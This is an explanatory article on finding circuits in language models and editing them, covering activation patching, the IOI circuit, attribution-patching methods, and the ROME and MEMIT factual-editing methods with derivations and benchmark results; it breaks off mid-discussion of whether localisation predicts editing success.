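# Using circuits found inside language models to repair or restrict them

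## What a circuit is and how it could be used to change a model

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. In language models, it mainly studies circuits. A circuit is a sparse set of the model's components, with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers began looking for circuits to explain models, but a growing number now want to use them to change models. They reason that if a few components produce a behaviour, changing only those components might repair or remove it and leave everything else as it was. Whether this works is an empirical question, and much depends on how researchers find the circuit and what kind of change they make.

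### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. A head forms a "query" at the current token, compares it with a "key" at each earlier one, and "attends to" the positions that match best, which means it copies information from them. MLP blocks are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Every head and block reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard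 function turns these into probabilities for the next token.

Components only add to the residual stream, so each one's output is directly available to all later components, even those several layers on. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computation graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. A circuit is a subgraph of that graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

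Researchers choose how finely to divide a model, and that choice greatly affects the size of the problem. In the models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), a graph of whole attention heads and MLP blocks has between 234 and 1,188 nodes, while a graph of individual MLP neurons has between 229,376 and 350,208.

### Patching and ablation on one sentence

The best-studied circuit completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured how well GPT-2 small does this task by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the difference reflects only the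 model's preference between the two names. Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Activation patching is a way to find which components contribute to the logit difference. Researchers run the model on a second sentence that differs from the first in a controlled way and store the activations. They then run it on the first sentence again, but replace one component's output with its stored output from the second. If the logit difference changes, the component contributes to it.

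The second sentence can swap the roles of the two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Wang and colleagues took the outputs of just 4 of the model's 144 attention heads from sentences with the roles swapped in this way and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one, although the right answer to the original sentence was still "Mary".

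What the experiment measures depends on the second sentence. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Patching from that sentence removes the evidence against "John", while patching from the role-reversed sentence also adds evidence against "Mary".

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest form sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output much like a constant. They instead set the output to its mean over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice. A third option is to substitute the component's output on a different input, which makes ablation and patching the same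 operation.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside their circuit, the logit difference was still about 3.1. When they also ablated the four heads from the patching experiment, it fell to 0.24, so the model barely favored the correct name. Feeding those heads the wrong signal instead makes the model favor the wrong name. This difference is useful for editing a model because it shows that ablating a head and changing its input can have different effects.

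### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, looking first for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input. At each step they used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets the altered output travel only along chosen connections. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and "S" stands for the subject, John.

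| Class | Heads | Layers | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous Token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | use that record to reach the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" | turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
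| Name Mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9–11 | final "to" | take over when the Name Movers are ablated |

The steps follow the order of the layers. By the middle of the network, the residual stream at the second "John" contains a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. The S-Inhibition heads, the four heads from the patching experiment, carry this signal to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the Name Movers. The Name Movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to.

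The S-Inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by reversing one at a time. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, with each signal set to 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The circuit therefore relies mainly on the position of the repeated name and less on its identity. A targeted repair requires this kind of detail, which a list of important heads alone would not have shown.

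The evidence is stronger for some parts of the circuit than for others. It is strong for the Name Movers, which placed the name they were given to attend to among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues did not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do. The circuit also includes only attention heads. The MLP blocks were left running in all the main experiments, and when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore move the names around, but the model needs other components as well to do the task.

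### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choosing how finely to divide the model, and patching repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. Their method, ACDC, automates the last step. It works from the model's output back to its input and deletes every connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold.

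ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the input to a component changes, by the change that a patch would make to that input. This estimate can be wrong because the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. An edge can have a gradient near zero even when patching it would change the loss a lot.

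Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences. The score of the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

$$
s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(e - e')\right)
$$

Here *z<sub>u</sub>* is the output of *u* on the original ("clean") sentence, and *z′<sub>u</sub>* is its output on the altered ("corrupted") one. *e* and *e′* are the token embeddings, or input vectors, of the two sentences. *L* is the loss, which for IOI is the negative of the logit difference, and ∇<sub>v</sub>*L* is its gradient with respect to the input of *v*. The formula reduces to plain EAP when *m* = 1; Hanna and colleagues used *m* = 5. A positive score means that corrupting the edge would hurt performance, and a negative score means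 that it would help. Hanna and colleagues built circuits from the edges with the largest absolute scores, to keep components that work against the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers.

The scores are still estimates. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits by faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, with 1 being a perfect match. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG found faithful circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, but EAP did not. On IOI, circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG, scored by logit difference, levelled off at 0.6.

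In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced the error of plain attribution patching mostly to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, which can't be detected by inspecting the component itself. They propose computing the leading error term, ½δ<sup>⊤</sup>*H*δ, where δ is the change in activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. If this term is about as large as the estimate, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, and one should recompute it. A multi-step version of the correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Someone about to edit ten heads can also patch those ten directly instead of relying on estimates.

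Learned-mask methods instead freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to train an adjustable switch on every edge. When training ends, they keep the edges whose switches are above a threshold, as *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of circuit discovery methods, found that EAP-IG performed best on average across four tasks. A learned mask has since overtaken it. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one ordering of all components for every circuit size at once, and reports a leaderboard score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

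The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components produce a much larger logit difference than the whole model does. A high score is useful for finding the parts that promote a behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how the model normally arrives at its answer. Mueller and colleagues provide a separate measure for that, the distance from 1. Arora and colleagues point out that large circuits dominate the leaderboard score, whereas someone editing a model cares most about small ones.

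### What one might want to change, and how

Work on editing has three recurring aims. The first is to correct an error. For example, GPT-2 small picks the wrong name more often when an IOI sentence mentions the indirect object twice. The second is to remove or forbid a behaviour, such as giving out dangerous knowledge. The third is to change a fact that is out of date or was always wrong. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to choose where in the model to make this kind of change.

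What a circuit needs to identify depends on the aim. Correcting an error requires knowing which step goes wrong, and the components involved should still work afterwards. Forbidding a behaviour requires finding every route by which the model can produce it, and a circuit that is faithful on its own may leave some out. For example, ablating all three regular Name Movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers compensate. Changing a fact requires the change to reach the other computations that use it.

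Developers can change a model's behaviour in two ways. A weight edit permanently changes the model's parameters and is saved in the checkpoint, the file of stored weights. An inference-time intervention changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The patching experiment on the S-Inhibition heads was an intervention of this kind, though it was done for measurement. An operator can apply such an intervention to only some inputs and can later remove it. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it, so it is a weak safeguard for a model whose weights are public. A weight edit is included in every copy of the edited model, but it affects every input that passes through the altered parameters, including inputs unrelated to the behaviour being changed.

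Going from a circuit to a weight edit also requires working out which parameters to change. Discovery methods measure how *activations* affect a model's output on particular inputs. They can show that a head's output matters for IOI sentences, but they don't directly show which of the head's parameters to alter, by how much, or what else those parameters do. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this gap in practice. Its discovery code runs on more than two hundred model architectures, but its editing code needs a separate map from components to weight matrices for each model family.

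Success has four standards. Suppose a company has a new chief executive and someone edits a model accordingly.

- **Efficacy**: the edit works on the inputs it was made for. The prompt "The chief executive of the company is" now yields the new name.
- **Generalisation**: it also holds for rephrased inputs and for what follows from it. The model gives the new name when a user asks who runs the firm, and the right city when a user asks where the firm's chief executive was born.
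- **Locality**: unrelated behaviour stays as it was, including the names of other companies' executives and the model's ability to do arithmetic.
- **Durability**: the change survives what happens to the model later, such as more training, further edits, or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory).

Any one of these four is easy to achieve if the others are ignored. For example, zeroing the whole network would fully block an unwanted behaviour, but it would block every other behaviour too. Durability has received the least attention in the usual definitions of a successful edit, but it could well matter most for a restriction that someone may want to undo. Seth and colleagues cite work that uses circuits to make unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, persist through quantization.

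Seth and colleagues divide their toolkit into discovery, evaluation and intervention, and testing the finished edit adds a fourth step. Evaluation comes before intervention because a circuit can matter to its task and still be a poor target for editing. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks often damages performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Testing requires a matched random control, in which the same intervention is applied to randomly chosen components of equal number and type, because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity. The 2022 method ROME, the best-known attempt to edit a model based on a localisation, predates most of these tools and involved much less evaluation between discovery and intervention.

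## How ROME locates a fact and rewrites it

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a language model's answer to a factual question by editing a single weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues designed it mainly to test a claim about where models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They measured which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact, then edited the weights that produce those states. They reasoned that if the model still gave the new answer when the question was rephrased, and its answers about other facts stayed the same, they had probably found where the fact was stored.

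In ROME, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model should continue with the object.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which takes three runs, is activation patching in the opposite direction from the IOI experiment. Researchers damage the input, restore some of the original activations and check whether the model recovers its original answer.

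1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
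3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researchers overwrite one state, at one token position and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of a state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which states carry the fact.

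Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring states in two regions of the map recovered much of the lost probability. One was the last layers at the prompt's last token, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. The other was the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring a single residual-stream vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, although the words that specify the question come later in the prompt.

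"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so the paper restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the subject's last token while holding every MLP output at that position at its corrupted value. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they must normally act through the MLP blocks above them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add its known properties to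 the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

Some subjects were exceptions to the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word of the name. Noise of only one standard deviation produced effects too small to interpret, but heavy noise can put the model in states that no real text would produce. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, avoided this by swapping the subject for another one, for instance "Pelé" for "Michael Jordan". They still found strong effects at the subject's last token in Mamba, a recurrent model with neither attention heads nor MLP blocks.

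The pattern also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers contributed more in those models. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, factual recall depends more on early attention than on MLP blocks.

Causal tracing identifies a site, not a full circuit. It doesn't list connections or test whether the site could produce the answer with the rest of the model ablated. The ten-layer windows also complicate editing, since ROME changes only one layer.

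### The MLP block as a memory

An MLP block has two weight matrices. The input matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual-stream vector into a longer vector of neuron activations. The output matrix turns those activations into the vector that the block adds to the stream.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that each neuron works as a small memory. Its input weights are a key, which responds to a pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value, which the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as passages that end in a time range or passages about television shows.

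A single neuron usually does not determine a layer's output. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's combined output was not the top token for any individual neuron. Changing a fact one neuron at a time could therefore be hard.

ROME treats the whole vector of activations as the key and the whole output vector as the value. The output matrix *W* then acts as a linear associative memory, in which multiplying *W* by a key *k* returns the value *v*. If the keys were at right angles to each other and had length 1, a matrix could return every value exactly, but it could hold only as many keys as it has columns. Real keys overlap, so the matrix can only fit the values approximately, and changing the output for one key changes it for others.

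*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to overwrite one entry in such a memory with as little damage as possible. The paper applied it to image generators, for example making a model that draws churches replace the tops of towers with treetops. ROME applies the same update to a language model.

### Deriving the update

The columns of *K* are the keys already in use, and the columns of *V* are their values. The derivation assumes that training has found the matrix *W* that minimizes the total squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². This matrix satisfies *WKK*<sup>⊤</sup> = *VK*<sup>⊤</sup>, by the standard least-squares result. The matrix *C* = *KK*<sup>⊤</sup> reflects how often and how strongly the keys point in each direction.

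The edited matrix *W*′ should keep the squared error as small as possible while returning the new value *v*<sub>∗</sub> for the key *k*<sub>∗</sub> exactly. This is least squares with an equality constraint, which a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ handles:

$$
\mathcal{L}(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(W'k_\ast - v_\ast)
$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *W*′ to zero gives

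$$
W'C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_\ast^{\top}
$$

Subtracting the condition that the old matrix satisfies, *WC* = *VK*<sup>⊤</sup>, removes the stored values:

$$
(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_\ast^{\top}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_\ast)^{\top}
$$

The constraint *W*′*k*<sub>∗</sub> = *v*<sub>∗</sub> then fixes Λ, and the full update is

$$
W' = W + \frac{(v_\ast - Wk_\ast)\,(C^{-1}k_\ast)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_\ast)^{\top}k_\ast}
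$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. The column is the error to correct, meaning the difference between the value we want and the value the layer returns now. The row determines which keys feel the correction. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$
(W' - W)\,k = \frac{k_\ast^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_\ast^{\top} C^{-1} k_\ast}\,(v_\ast - Wk_\ast)
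$$

The edit therefore shifts the output for every key along the same line, by an amount that depends on how similar the key is to *k*<sub>∗</sub>. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris and another Seattle landmark has a similar key, the output for that landmark also shifts some way towards Paris.

*V* drops out of the formula, which helps because nobody can list the values a trained model has stored. The derivation also assumes less about training than it appears to. If we define *V* as the layer's current outputs, so that *V* = *WK*, the old matrix fits perfectly and the same update follows. The formula then gives the smallest change to those outputs that still installs the new value.

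### A worked example

Take a memory with two inputs and two outputs. Let *W* be the identity matrix, so each key returns itself, and let *C* be diagonal with entries 4 and 1. *C* would have these entries if the model had stored the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. We want the key *k*<sub>∗</sub> = (1, 1) to return *v*<sub>∗</sub> = (3, 1).

The layer currently returns (1, 1) for this key, so the error is (2, 0). *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>∗</sub> is (0.25, 1), and its product with *k*<sub>∗</sub> is 1.25. The update is therefore

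$$
\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The table compares the result with what happens if *C* is the identity, which treats both directions as equally common.

| Key | Output before | Output after, *C* = diag(4, 1) | Output after, *C* = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
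| (1, 0), the common key | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1), the rare key | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both versions install the new value exactly. Without the key statistics, the first output rises by 1 for both the common key and the rare one. With them, the rise shrinks to 0.4 for the common key but grows to 1.6 for the rare one. Over the five stored keys, using the statistics reduces the total squared change from 4 × 1² + 1² = 5 to 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2.

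### Finding the key, the value and the statistics

In a real model, each quantity in the formula comes from running the model on text.

The key *k*<sub>∗</sub> is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, in the layer to be edited. This vector varies with the words before the subject, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over short random prefixes generated by the model. In the implementation they describe, they used 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on their main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

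Meng and colleagues found the value *v*<sub>∗</sub> by gradient descent, keeping all the model's weights fixed. They searched for a vector that, as the MLP block's output at the subject's last token, makes the model predict the new object. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for the prompt "[subject] is a" close to what they were, to stop an edit to the Space Needle's location from also making the model describe it as something other than a tower. The search takes up to 20 optimisation steps, so only the insertion of the new value has a closed-form solution.

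"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" estimates *C* from 100,000 activation vectors collected from Wikipedia text, using all tokens, not only names. *C* needs to be computed only once per layer. Its scale doesn't matter for ROME, because it cancels between the fraction's numerator and denominator.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME edited layer 18, which is near the middle of the range of layers where causal tracing showed an MLP effect. An edit took about two seconds on a single GPU.

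### The original results

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other ways to change a fact. They fine-tuned the MLP output matrix of one layer on the new statement, and in a constrained version they also limited how far each weight could move. KE and MEND are auxiliary networks that learn to predict a suitable weight change. Knowledge Neurons uses gradients to pick out individual neurons and then alters their output weights.

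The first benchmark was zsRE, a set of question-answering records with true facts. On 10,000 records, ROME's efficacy was 99.8%, but plain fine-tuning reached 99.6% and a version of MEND trained on zsRE reached 99.4%. On paraphrased questions, ROME did well but fell short of the KE and MEND versions trained for the benchmark. Locality, which the paper calls specificity, was nearly the same for every method, with accuracy on unrelated facts between 23% and 25%, compared with 24.2% before any edit. These unrelated facts were chosen at random, so the test could miss damage to subjects that resemble the edited one, where damage is most likely.

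Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability, such as one that puts a university from Ankara in Glasgow. An edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. Generalisation applies the same test to paraphrases. Locality applies the reverse test to similar subjects, so for other institutions in Ankara, "Ankara" should remain more probable than "Glasgow". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, in percent except for the score.

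| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
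| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME also made it apply the change to paraphrases without giving the same answer for neighbouring subjects. ROME scored slightly higher on GPT-J, at 91.5. The poor result for Knowledge Neurons is consistent with the view that the whole activation vector acts as the key. It is weak evidence, though, because the comparison used a reimplementation with default settings, and the method was first demonstrated on BERT, a different kind of model.

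Fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because it changed the same type of matrix as ROME, though in a different layer. Meng and colleagues searched over layers and chose layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the constrained version. ROME therefore differs from fine-tuning both in where it edits and in how it computes the change, and the table can't separate the effects of these two differences.

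*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tested the location by running ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, matching the causal traces. The paper also tested fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33, where attention had its largest effect. The model then repeated the new fact for the original prompt but not for paraphrases. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that causal tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer is best to edit.

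The benchmark scores only compare two probabilities, so they miss some problems in the text that an edited model writes. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less likely to rate it as more fluent. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, despite the loss term meant to prevent this. An edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland worked better, and the model then wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby.

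Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits one fact at a time, and that they intended it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale updating. They also say that each edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the second sentence has a different subject and therefore a different key. They did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

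A rank-one change is also easy to find afterwards. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used singular value decomposition to split edited matrices into rank-one pieces, then deleted the largest few. They needed neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 11 pieces restored the model's original answer in 94.5% of cases. The best results were 80% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. The method can help remove false facts planted in a model, but it could also remove edits meant as lasting restrictions on a model with public weights.

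### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

Applying ROME repeatedly soon breaks the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that ROME worked well on GPT-J for up to 10 facts and got worse from 32 onwards. The paper's replacement, MEMIT, inserts all the facts together and spreads them over several layers.

Within one layer, MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key return its value exactly. It minimises the squared error over the old and new associations together, which gives

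$$
\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}
$$

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, the columns of *K*<sub>1</sub> are the new keys, and the columns of *R* are the errors to correct. *C*<sub>0</sub> holds the statistics of the old keys, multiplied by a constant. The scale of these statistics now matters because it sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set the constant to 15,000; higher values preserved more of the model's behaviour but weakened the edits.

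For a single new fact, MEMIT's formula is ROME's with 1 added to the denominator. In the worked example, the denominator would be 2.25 instead of 1.25, so the first output for *k*<sub>∗</sub> would rise from 1 to about 2.1 instead of 3. This compromises between storing the new fact and preserving the old ones. Meng and colleagues suggest that ROME generalises slightly better than MEMIT when there are few edits because its constraint is strict.

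MEMIT edits the range of layers where holding the MLP outputs fixed changes the causal tracing results most, which is layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3, changing each MLP output matrix to supply part of the gap between this vector and the current one. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then recomputes the activations, because the change alters the inputs to every later layer. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The layers can share the edit because their outputs add up in the residual stream.

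These are the results after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

All of ROME's figures are close to 50%, the result expected from choosing randomly between the old answer and the new one. MEND barely changed the model. Fine-tuning has respectable scores, but the edited model could no longer write coherent text. A measure of variety in its wording fell from 622 to 294, while MEMIT kept it at 620. MEMIT's locality was still almost 10 points below that of the unedited model. On GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 82.0.

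MEMIT's edits still work in only one direction, and it does worse on some relations, such as which sport an athlete plays. Its capacity, though larger than ROME's, is also limited. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model forgets earlier edits and other knowledge as edits accumulate. MEMIT is still used as a standard example of editing by location, for instance in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

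### Why facts were an easy case

ROME depends on some properties of factual recall that make it easier to edit. Recall already has the form of a lookup, in which a given subject leads to a given property, and ROME has to change only one linear matrix. The target is simple, in the easiest case a single next token, so gradient descent has a clear objective when it searches for the new value. Once the key and value are known, least squares gives the new weights in closed form.

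The matrix that ROME edits doesn't have to be in an MLP block. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to three different projection matrices in Mamba and got high scores with each over a range of early and middle layers. The method also doesn't seem to require that recall happen mainly in MLP blocks. Youssef and colleagues obtained enough successful ROME edits in Qwen2.5 7B to study them, despite evidence that Qwen models rely more on attention. ROME requires a linear map whose input identifies the subject and whose output can influence the answer.

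The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has only one of these four properties, a simple target. The right answer is one name, which makes success easy to score, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out.

The most basic difference is that the model has not stored the answer. "Mary" is correct because of where the names occur in the prompt, and in the next prompt the correct name may be "John" or "Sally", so no fixed key-value pair can express the behaviour. An edit that made one particular activation vector return "Mary" would make the model favour Mary, and it would then be wrong whenever Mary was the subject. Repairing the behaviour requires changing a rule that works for any pair of names.

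The rule is also spread over the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, rather than contained in a single matrix. Each head has separate weights for its queries, its keys, the information it copies and the output it writes. Some of these weights are linear maps, so one could apply a rank-one update to the output matrix of a Name Mover. That would change what the head writes after it has attended to a name, but not which name it attends to, because the S-Inhibition heads in earlier layers control that. Changing the S-Inhibition heads alters the inputs of all the later heads, including the Backup Name Movers.

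The closed-form solution fails for the same part of the computation. An attention head computes where to attend by multiplying queries by keys and passing the results through a nonlinear function, so the output is not a linear function of the weights and the least-squares derivation doesn't apply. Bau and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in image generators, where nonlinear steps follow the edited matrix. They kept the update direction *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>∗</sub> and found the rest of the update by gradient descent. In a circuit with no fixed key, even that direction is undefined. The remaining option is ordinary training on examples of the desired behaviour, using the circuit only to choose which weights may change.

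## Whether locating a mechanism tells you where to edit

ROME's choice of layer depends on the inference that if a component causes a behaviour, editing that component is the best way to change the behaviour. Researchers often also infer the converse, concluding from a successful edit that the edited component caused the behaviour. Meng and colleagues relied on both inferences in designing and testing ROME. Later experiments count against both, although a different kind of localisation may be a better guide to where to edit.

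### Whether tracing predicts the success of an edit

Meng and colleagues compared tracing results with editing results only as averages over many facts. These averages can agree even if the two results are unrelated for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore compared them for each fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time. Many traces peaked outside layers 4–9 (counting from 1), the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some peaked in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20. If tracing is a guide to editing, a fact should be easiest to change where its own trace is strongest. The paper tested this by editing every fact separately at nine layers spread over the model's 28.

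Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

$$
\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}
$$

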